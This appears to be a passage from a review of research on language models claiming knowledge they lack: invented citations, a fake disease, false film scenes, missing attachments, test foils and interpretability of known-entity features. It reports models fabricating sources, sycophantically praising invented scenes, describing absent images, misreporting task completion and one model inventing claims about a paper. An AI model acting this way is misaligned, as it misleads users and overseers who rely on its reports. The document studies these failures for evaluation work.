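The indirect question is modeled on police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun. Open questions work better because they have many possible wrong answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them. If it has learned who wrote a paper, those names have most of the probability and come up in nearly every session. Otherwise, the probability is spread over many researchers who could plausibly have written it, so the names vary between sessions.

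Suppose that a model, when asked who wrote an invented paper, is equally likely to name any of 20 teams. It has a 1 in 400 chance of naming the same team in three sessions. If it also has a 70% chance of answering yes when asked directly whether the paper exists, it will answer yes in all three sessions about a third of the time, so its answers to the direct question will often look consistent. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", a model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one answer and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

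Both kinds of question worked fairly well for GPT-4. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.887 for the outright direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. If the two familiarity curves are normal and equally wide, these areas correspond to d′ values of about 1.7 and 1.6. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither kind worked well for the three weakest models. Averaging the two kinds worked best for every model.

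With a d′ of 1.7 and a threshold midway between the curves, GPT-4 would keep about 80% of its 532 real titles and 20% of its 468 invented ones. About 18% of the remaining references would still be fake, compared with 47% before the check. The check is also slow because it takes dozens of queries per title, and Agrawal and colleagues call it impractically expensive.

A model can answer consistently about a work it does not know. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of three sessions, it attributed the non-existent *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* to John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The indirect question therefore fails to detect an invented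 title that closely resembles a famous one. The opposite error also occurs when a model recognises a real title but cannot recall who wrote it.

The study includes real and invented works, a question about whether they exist, and an ROC curve, which is most of what a signal detection test of familiarity needs. But each model judged only titles it had produced, so the lists differed between models, and the real works were ones the model already remembered to some extent. GPT-4's larger area under the curve may partly reflect an easier list. Agrawal and colleagues also do not report c. Giving all 6,000 titles to every model and reporting hit and false-alarm rates for the plain direct question would fill most of these gaps.

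Later work suggests that invented references have become less common but have not disappeared. The literature review in Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* reports that accuracy seems to have improved with newer models and to be higher for more specific requests. The references models recommend also tend to have shorter titles and fewer authors, perhaps because these are easier to recall. A real reference can still be misleading, since the medical references models provide usually do not fully support the text that cites them.

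### Real papers that models have not learned

Thelwall tested whether language models recognise real journal articles without searching the web. He gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked for the journal, the year, the first author's affiliation and the number of citations. The articles formed ten sets. One contained 979 of the most cited articles of that year, another 951 that nobody had cited, and each of the other eight came from a single large journal. Six other models answered the same questions about the highly cited and uncited sets.

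Most answers were wrong, even for the most cited articles. The table shows the share of correct answers from the two OpenAI models. Thelwall counted any author's affiliation as correct, not just the first author's, because the database did not match authors with affiliations.

| Question | 4o-mini, highly cited | 4o-mini, uncited | GPT-4.1, highly cited | GPT-4.1, uncited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 32.6% | 2.7% | 56.8% | 6.4% |
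| Affiliation | 13.6% | 6.7% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Year | 48.4% | 29.8% | 57.0% | 21.5% |

The five other models, all with freely downloadable weights, named the journal for 24% to 40% of the highly cited articles and 1% to 3% of the uncited ones. None got any affiliation right for an uncited article.

Naming the correct journal is the best evidence here that a model knows an article. Every reference to an article includes the journal, so a model has had many chances to learn it if the article is highly cited. Naming the correct year is much weaker evidence, because a model that always guesses a recent year will often be right. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o-mini on the journals of uncited articles but worse on their years, which would be odd if both questions measured knowledge of the article.

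Even when a model names the correct journal, it may have inferred it from the abstract. ChatGPT 4o-mini identified the journal for 42% of *Physical Review B* articles, which had a median of 9 citations, but for only 6% of *Chemical Engineering Journal* articles, which had a median of 45. The model probably had few candidates for an abstract about solid-state physics. Its most frequent answer for *Physical Review B* articles was the sister journal *Physical Review Letters*. Within *Chemical Engineering Journal*, it did worse on the more cited articles. For one article with 448 citations, it gave the wrong journal and year and estimated zero citations.

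Some of the knowledge was probably real, or at least the matches did not come only from naming famous universities. When Thelwall shuffled 4o-mini's answers among the highly cited articles, the share of affiliations that matched fell from 13.6% to 1.2%. The model had therefore linked some articles to the right institutions, though perhaps only through their subjects.

The study does not measure how often the models answered that they did not know. In a pilot with 25 articles, Thelwall asked ChatGPT to "report" the facts, and it often left fields blank or replied that the title and abstract did not contain the information. He then changed "report" to "guess", which mostly stopped these responses. Because the prompt asked for a guess and not for what the model knew, a wrong answer is not a false claim of familiarity. Thelwall also counted refusals and placeholder answers as wrong, so the error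 rates combine abstentions with wrong guesses.

Some figures still indicate roughly how often 4o-mini declined to guess. When Thelwall compared its citation estimates with the real counts, he left out articles for which it gave no estimate. The number of articles left in the comparison implies that it gave none for about 13% of the articles outside the uncited set. The share was about 7% for highly cited articles and 32% for *Chemical Engineering Journal*. For affiliations, 4o-mini often answered "University of XYZ", including for almost a quarter of the articles in each of two engineering journals. This answer is hard to classify because it follows the required format and contains no admission of ignorance, but no reader would mistake it for a fact. GPT-4.1 never gave this answer for an uncited article and named real institutions instead, so its wrong answers are harder to spot.

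These results show that a familiarity test's hit rate could depend heavily on the choice of targets. GPT-4.1 could not name the journal for 43% of the most cited articles of 2021, so even a list of famous papers may include many that a model could truthfully deny knowing.

Thelwall's results apply only to models that answer from memory. With web search, ChatGPT 5 correctly gave the journal, date, first author and affiliation of one of the 7,976 *Energies* articles. Answering from memory, 4o-mini had identified the journal for only 26 of them.

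### A biography that nobody has digitised

Search helps less when a book's title is online but its text is not. An informal test in 2026 used *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a Victorian headmaster. The edition was 2,000 copies, and the tester found no sign that anyone had digitised it. After reading the book, he told GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that he had just finished the chapter on Fry's time at Durham, and asked what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

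The model answered at every reasoning setting the tester tried and never mentioned that it could not read the book. At the highest setting, it called the description slightly generous and attributed the supposed exaggeration to the biographer's admiration for his subject. It had found an online school register that listed Fry in the cricket team, and used this to judge a passage it had never seen. The tester said the model's account of the passage was almost entirely wrong.

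He then also asked for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. At one of the lower reasoning settings, the model now said it could not access the text. At the others, it gave much the same answers but added words like "tentative". A general request for caution may make a model sound less certain without making it disclose that it cannot access the source.

The user says that he has read the passage and asks only for an opinion, so the question strongly presupposes that the model knows it. Search may even have made the false claim more convincing by adding real details about Fry. When MuninAI's models searched for a fabricated paper, the lack of results gave them good reason to doubt the title, but every search for *Doctor Fry* confirmed that the book existed.

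The test is very small, with one book, one main question and one model. The tester hasn't published what the passage says, so that he can reuse the question, and others therefore can't check how wrong the answers were. But the model would have misled the user about having read the passage even if it had guessed the contents correctly. A larger version could use several dozen such books, along with others whose full text the model can access.

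### Scenes that are not in the film

A model may know a work well and still accept an invented part of it. In the Conway Daily Sun, a Rochester Institute of Technology researcher who studies this describes asking ChatGPT about its favourite scene in *Good Will Hunting*, then asking, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in detail.

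The study behind that article is *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* by Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025). They repeated the conversation with 12 models for 1,000 popular films. They first checked that the model was familiar with the film, then asked about the model's favourite character and scene, and then about the Hitler reference. If the model did not confirm one, they insisted that they meant an explicit reference. On average, the models confirmed a reference in 41% of the films when first asked about it and in 53% after the researchers insisted. The researchers found a reference in only 11.6% of the films when they checked subtitles and screenplays.

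Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o confirmed a reference in 55% of the films after both questions, compared with 68% for GPT-5. The results also depended on what the researchers asked about. GPT-4o confirmed a reference in 65% of the films when asked about a dinosaur and in 49% when asked about a time machine.

Some of the films do mention Hitler, so this experiment allows a signal detection analysis, with those films as targets and the others as foils. Most tests of invented items do not allow this. Dutta and colleagues report each model's recall, which is its hit rate, and its precision, the share of its confirmations that were right. The false-alarm rate can be calculated from these. Claude Opus 4, for example, confirmed a reference in about 34 of the 115 films that have one. Its precision was 37%, so it confirmed about 92 in total, and 58 of these were false alarms among the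 roughly 880 films without a reference. The next table gives the results of this calculation for the study's five main models.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.16 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.84 | −0.79 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.04 | −1.19 |

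The false-alarm rates differ by a factor of more than ten, but the five values of d′ are close together. Claude and DeepSeek differ mostly in their threshold for agreeing. Claude rarely agreed that a film mentions Hitler, even when it does, and failed to confirm 70% of the genuine references. DeepSeek usually agreed, whether or not the film mentions him. Claude is therefore much better for a user who misremembers a film, though DeepSeek would more often confirm a correct memory.

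These values are approximate. Searching the dialogue for words such as "Hitler" and "Nazi" misses visual references such as a portrait on a wall, so a few of the false alarms may be correct answers. Some of the hits may be undeserved, since a model gets credit for confirming a reference even if it then describes the wrong scene. A second language model classified the answers and made some mistakes. Comparing d′ between models with such different thresholds also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. But the thresholds are far enough apart that none of this is likely to reverse their order.

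A model that knows a film's plot may still be unable to reject a passing mention of Hitler, because the mention need not contradict the plot. Dutta and colleagues' main method, HAUNT, uses false statements that the model has good reason to reject. The model first writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. It then sees the statements without their labels and judges whether each is true, with "I don't know" as an option. Finally, in a conversation, a user presents the two false statements as favourite scenes.

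When the models gave a definite answer about whether their own statements about films were true, they were right 92% to 99% of the time. In the conversation, however, DeepSeek accepted 64.6% of the false scenes, Gemini 58.7%, GPT-5 13.3%, Grok 11.2% and Claude very few. The results for novels were similar. Most of the scenes a model accepted were ones it had correctly judged false when asked directly.

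DeepSeek and Gemini often did more than agree. DeepSeek, for example, made up a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When later told that the user loved the scene, it called the scene gut-wrenching and underrated, and explained why it was so moving. Dutta and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy fits both the praise and the contrast between the two steps, since the wording changed while the model's knowledge stayed the same.

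Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek were about equally accurate when they judged statements from all five models, at 91% to 92%, but Grok accepted far fewer false scenes in conversation. Testing only true-or-false judgements would not have revealed this difference. However, no user in the conversational step praises a scene that really happens. Claude's caution about genuine Hitler references is a reason to include such scenes, which would show whether a model that rejects false scenes also rejects real ones.

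Dutta and colleagues also tried the method on 162 of the most cited research papers. The models judged statements about these papers well and resisted the false ones in conversation. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about ordinary papers, since the 162 are among the best-known works in science. Thelwall's results suggest that models would have much less information to check a false statement against for a paper that is merely well cited.

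### Documents that never arrived

When a user forgets to attach a file, the model can notice without remembering anything, because everything it has received is in the conversation. Even so, models often describe the missing file's contents.

OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI presented this as evidence that GPT-5 was more honest about what it could not do. The company suggested that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about completing a task, because training rewards them for apparent success.

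The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released four months later with GPT-5.2, groups the questions by how strictly they specify the form of the answer.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 put the required format ahead of admitting that the image was missing. A model that may only output an integer has no permitted way to say that it sees no chart, just as one prompt in the bacteria study gave models no permitted way to reject an invented species. This can explain the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not the rise from 34% to 54% on lenient prompts. The format hardly affected GPT-5.1. The 9% for GPT-5 comes from an earlier publication, and OpenAI may have changed the test in between, so comparing only the figures within the table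 is safer.

Other companies' models have this problem too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

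The descriptions included specific details such as car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. It sometimes noticed that the image was missing or reported a normal result, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, and included heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

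Asadi and colleagues argue that describing a missing image differs from inventing a citation. A model that makes up a reference for an essay adds a false detail to a real task, while a model that describes a missing image is mistaken about what the task contains. The distinction is useful but less sharp than they suggest, because a model that summarizes a non-existent paper also treats something absent as present. The clearer difference is that a model only has to check its input to notice a missing image, but has to judge the limits of its own memory to reject an invented paper.

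Right answers do not prove that a model saw the image either. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when tested without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outperformed radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. Evidently, models can infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. *Doctor Fry* raised a similar problem because models could answer many questions about Fry's life from other sources, so the tester had to ask about the book itself.

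When the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its answers were markedly less accurate than when it wrongly assumed there was an image. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes models more conservative. A researcher who wants to know whether a model notices missing images should leave them out without saying so, because a prompt that mentions their absence can't test this.

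Like a list made only of foils, these tests need a comparison with cases where the document is supplied. The hit rate would be the share of supplied images that the model acknowledges and describes, and it should be close to 100% for any usable system. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar comparison between a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model is not basing them on the image.

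An AI agent may fail to obtain a document without the user knowing. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a case in which an agent tries to download a document, receives an error, and must write a status report for someone who can't see the error. The honest response is to report the failure, but the agent might instead make up a file path or confirm that the task is complete. An explicit error message should be easier to notice than an attachment that is silently missing. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. When every call to the browsing tool returned an error, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave deceptive answers about 9% of the time, far less often than when images were missing, although the questions also differed.

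A model may also have access to a document and not open it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5, while helping with that paper, presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the paper's design, one of which misdescribed the purpose of a script. After the author noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, the model admitted that it had made the claims up. The accurate tables would have made the false claims easier to believe. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

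Designers can prevent some of these errors before the model answers. A scanned PDF often contains only pictures of pages, so ordinary software extracts no text from it and the model receives an empty document. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system for a Japanese university hospital that gives the model images of the pages instead. The designers also decided against giving the model only the relevant passages of a long attachment, because it might then answer as if it had read the whole document. The model receives the full text unless it is too long, in which case the model receives none of it and has to work through the file with other tools.

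## When an invented item becomes known

A foil works only while nobody has written about it. Once its name is on the web, a model can find it by searching or learn it in training, so a claim to know it may be true. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how quickly this can happen by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink.

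In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher explains that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into language models, so she did not invent the disease as a foil. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

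### Bixonimania

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat bixonimania as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A peer-reviewed paper cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes the story |
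| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

The preprints are full of jokes. Their lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the fictional authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and call their results impressive because "this entire paper is made up". In *Bixonimania* (2024), they recruit "fifty made-up individuals" and find a stronger effect in skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. Neither abstract mentions that anything is invented, so a chatbot or doctor who read only the abstracts could miss most of the jokes.

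In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the condition, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

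This last result is the best evidence that the chatbots had come across the condition. A model asked what bixonimania is may make something up, as the models in PhantomBench did for a third of the invented terms. But a model is very unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" in response to pink eyelids unless it has seen the word before.

It is less clear how it reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the chatbots were repeating the claims within weeks of the first post, and training and releasing a model usually takes much longer. Live web search, which she also mentions, better explains these early answers. Testing the same models with search switched off would have helped settle the question.

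In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, among whom those with more severe circles spent more time on screens. In discussing this result, the paper describes bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the problem and cites the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström says that this made the chatbots treat the condition as better established. That is plausible, since they could now find it in the journal, but she gives no comparison of their answers before and after the paper.

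*Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) was online for nearly two years before the preprint server withdrew it for "fabricated and non-authentic content."

### Knowing a fake

At the start of 2024, bixonimania would have made a good foil, because any model that claimed to know it would have been wrong. A model that has since read the preprints does know the name and can accurately report what they contain. If it tells a patient that the condition is real, it is wrong because it trusted a bad source. This is a serious fault in a medical chatbot, perhaps worse than making up a definition, because every chatbot that reads the same source can repeat the same false diagnosis. But it is not overclaiming, and fixing it requires making the model better at judging sources rather than at recognising what it does not know.

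The item can now also mislead a tester in the opposite direction. After *Nature* published the story, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. A model with information about the hoax will answer that bixonimania is fake. Most scoring rules would count this as correctly rejecting an unfamiliar name, even though the model was recalling a well-known hoax.

Even a few such items can change a model's scores. Model B, in the earlier example, claimed to know 60 of 100 real papers and 10 of 100 invented ones, which gave it a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. Suppose that 10 of the foils leak onto the web, and that Model B then claims to know 8 of them and 9 of the other 90, the same rate as before for the rest. Its false-alarm rate rises to 17%, its d′ falls to 1.21 and its c falls to 0.35. It now seems less discriminating and less cautious, although it treats unknown names as it did before. If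 Model B had instead learned that all 10 were fakes and denied knowing them, its false-alarm rate would have fallen to 9% and its d′ would have risen to 1.59.

### Invented experts with real publication records

Osmanovic Thunström spread her invention on purpose, but other invented names spread unintentionally, because language models keep producing them and people publish the results. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent experts, using 30 prompts for a single expert and 30 for a pair. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its single-expert answers and paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers to the pair prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced Aris Thorne 93% of the time. The tendency is weaker in newer Claude models, with Opus 4.7 using Elena Vasquez in 10% of its single-expert answers.

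These names then appear as authors of papers. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper to Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and get a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals also use for their articles. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that no registered journal uses and found 1,655 fabricated papers listed as published in them. Elena Vasquez was the most common author name.

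Only 77 of the 1,655 papers list Elena Vasquez, and none of the other most frequent authors, such as Liam Chen with 74 papers, was a favourite of the models tested. Brzozowski and Chung stress that they found her without searching for her name, though this is less striking because they chose the two journal titles from papers they had already linked to such names. Still, she is a clear case of an invented author with dozens of papers that have working DOIs. Elara Voss, a favourite of the GPT models, has an author page on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers.

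A tester who asked about "the materials scientist Elena Vasquez" and counted every description of her work as a false alarm might penalise a model that was trained on papers attributed to her. Those papers exist even though their author and journal do not, so the model's claim to know them could be true. Brzozowski and Chung also point out that real people share these invented names.

The problem is likely to grow. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that a company selling AI-generated medical research named an Elena Vasquez as its founder. Brzozowski told the outlet that text containing the favourite names is now feeding back into the training data of all models trained on the web. Models that never favoured the name Elena Vasquez may therefore learn it too.

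### What models invent alike

Models also invent similar things about concepts that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics. The researchers then put every question to all 13 models, some of which sometimes refused to answer. Because the concepts were made up, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the option marked by the model that wrote the question.

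Half of the questions were direct, meaning the writer made up the concept and the question together. For the other half, the writer first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then based the question on that paragraph, which the answering models never saw.

| | Direct questions | Paragraph-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the models answered | 89% | 98% |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 54% | 86% |
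| Correct guesses by the researchers | 35% | 55% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Some of the models' success comes from clues in the questions. In the paragraph-based ones, the longest option was often the correct one. But when Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves, they did much worse than the models, so the models must also use clues that people do not notice. Memorised text is unlikely to explain the result, because Google searches found nothing relevant for more than 90% of the concepts. The researchers suspect that the models extrapolate alike because they train on similar data.

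The prompt told the models to reply only with the letter of an option, which left them no permitted way to reject a concept, so the very high answering rates cannot simply be read as false-alarm rates. Claude 3 Opus still refused 56% of the direct questions, but only 13% of the paragraph-based ones. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the paragraphs and asked whether the concepts were real, the models often correctly said they were not. They were much less likely to choose an added option saying that the concept did not exist. All 13 models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

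Foils written by a model may seem unusually natural to other models, which would make the false-alarm rate higher than for foils written by a person, especially where the model had worked out a detailed background for each one. The tester also could not treat matching details as proof of a leak. A model that describes an invented concept just as its inventor did may have encountered a leaked description, or it may have generated the same details independently.

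HalluLens generates foils with models from different companies. This is sensible, since Zhou and colleagues found that models did better on direct questions written by models from their own family. But mixing companies cannot remove what all the models have in common. It may also matter less for abstention, because whether a model refused a question depended mostly on the model answering it rather than the model that wrote it.

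### Keeping foils usable

The safest approach is to generate new foils for each test, using a procedure that does not rely on the first name a model produces. Researchers could recombine parts of real names at random, as PhantomBench does, and publish the procedure instead of the list. A new list may be harder or easier than the old one, so it is worth testing the same model on both. With 100 foils in each list and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the two results could differ by 8 percentage points by chance alone.

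The list should also stay private. Publishing it would expose the foils, and testing can too, since a company may keep the prompts that people send to its models. But outsiders can't check the items on a private list, as in the *Doctor Fry* test. A reasonable compromise is to publish a small sample and never use it again.

Testers should record when they created each foil so that they can compare that date with a model's training cutoff (the end of its training data). A name coined after the cutoff can be in the data only by coincidence. Bixonimania is therefore still a usable foil for a model whose data ends before March 2024, if the model cannot search the web.

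Publication dates are not always reliable for this purpose. The fabricated Zenodo papers are dated 2020 to 2023, but registration records show that 99% of them received their DOIs in March and April 2026. A tester who believed the printed dates would wrongly conclude that the papers could be in the training data of a model trained in 2024.

Nobody knows how much text a model needs before it learns an invented item in training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Zhou and colleagues put modern training sets at around ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so 0.001% would be about 100 million tokens, far more than two blog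 posts and two short preprints.

A name can spread at any time, so testers should search for each foil and its close variants before every use. They should also search in more than one place. In May 2026, all 1,655 fabricated papers were registered with DataCite, the organisation behind Zenodo's DOIs, but Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them. An empty search result lowers the risk but does not remove it, since models may also train on text that search engines do not cover.

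Once a foil has appeared in a paper or a news story, testers should retire it for any model trained afterwards and for any model that can search the web. This applies to "cholarine", which may already have been in GPT-3.5's training data, to "subjunctive scaling", and to the examples printed in the HalluLens and PhantomBench papers. Retired foils can still be used to test how well models judge sources. A researcher could give a model the bixonimania preprints, ask for advice about pink eyelids, and see whether it notices that the patients are made up.

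## Whether the model can tell that it does not know

A model that summarises an invented paper says something false, but it is dishonest only if it in some sense registered that the paper was unfamiliar. If the model could not distinguish the invented title from the titles of papers it knows, the summary is an honest error. A false-alarm rate does not separate these cases, so researchers compare the model's claim with its other answers or examine what happens inside the model before it answers.

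### Comparing a claim with the model's own belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. A false statement that matches the model's belief is inaccurate but not dishonest. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

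Their benchmark has 1,500 examples. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict or the model lacks the knowledge, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie. Among the ten models in their main table, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so accuracy tests are a poor way to measure honesty.

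The benchmark contains no invented sources, but the method would also work on them. With the telemedicine article that Bard made up for Born, for example, a tester would ask a model in several separate conversations whether the article exists, and then ask for a summary in another.

| Neutral answers about whether it exists | What a summary would then be |
|---|---|
| Always no | A lie, if the model also intends to mislead |
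| Always yes | An honest error |
| Mixed, or "I don't know" | Not a lie, because there is no belief to contradict |

The result in the last row would probably be common, because a model that answers yes four times in five gives three matching answers only about half the time.

Gemini 3.6 Flash looks bad by the first row, since it explained at least 35% of PhantomBench's invented terms despite rejecting them when asked directly. But Ren and colleagues build intent into their scenarios by giving the model a motive, rather than checking for intent, and a bare question about what a term means provides no motive. They also avoid prompts that might change the model's belief, such as ones that cite new evidence. A request to explain a term is weak evidence that the term exists, because people seldom ask about terms that don't. If the request persuades the model that the term is real, the model isn't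 hiding its belief when it explains the term.

### Features for known and unknown names

When a language model reads a name, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers help represent many unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from many thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as sports or unfamiliar names.

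In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the end of a name for one group and mostly inactive for the other.

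Some features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", while its unknown-name counterpart was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations as if the feature were very active. Steering with the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Steering with the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall.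 The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. A model can therefore have activations that separate known names from unknown ones and still claim to know both, as we would expect if its threshold for claiming familiarity were low. The unknown names belonged to real entities, though, so this was not a test with foils.

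### A default refusal that known names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The tracing suggests that the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, and a name the model does not recognise strengthens them. Other features promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

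Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the features directly. Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be large relative to the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

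The researchers also found a case where this mechanism failed. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-answer features, and those features inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

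This misfire matters for familiarity tests because testers often build foils from familiar parts. "Mycobacterium ferrum" contains a real genus, and an invented book can have a real author. The familiar part might suppress the default refusal even though the model knows nothing about the whole. Nobody has traced this for such foils, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers indirect support. It found that wrong answers that draw on knowledge of a familiar subject produce activations much like those of right answers, whereas wrong answers about a subject the model knows nothing about are easier to detect. It argues that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

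### Whether the model uses these features

Steering can show that a feature is able to change a model's answer, but not that the feature normally does so. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) first repeated the Gemma results. The known-name feature separated 800 known and unknown entities with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with an area of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

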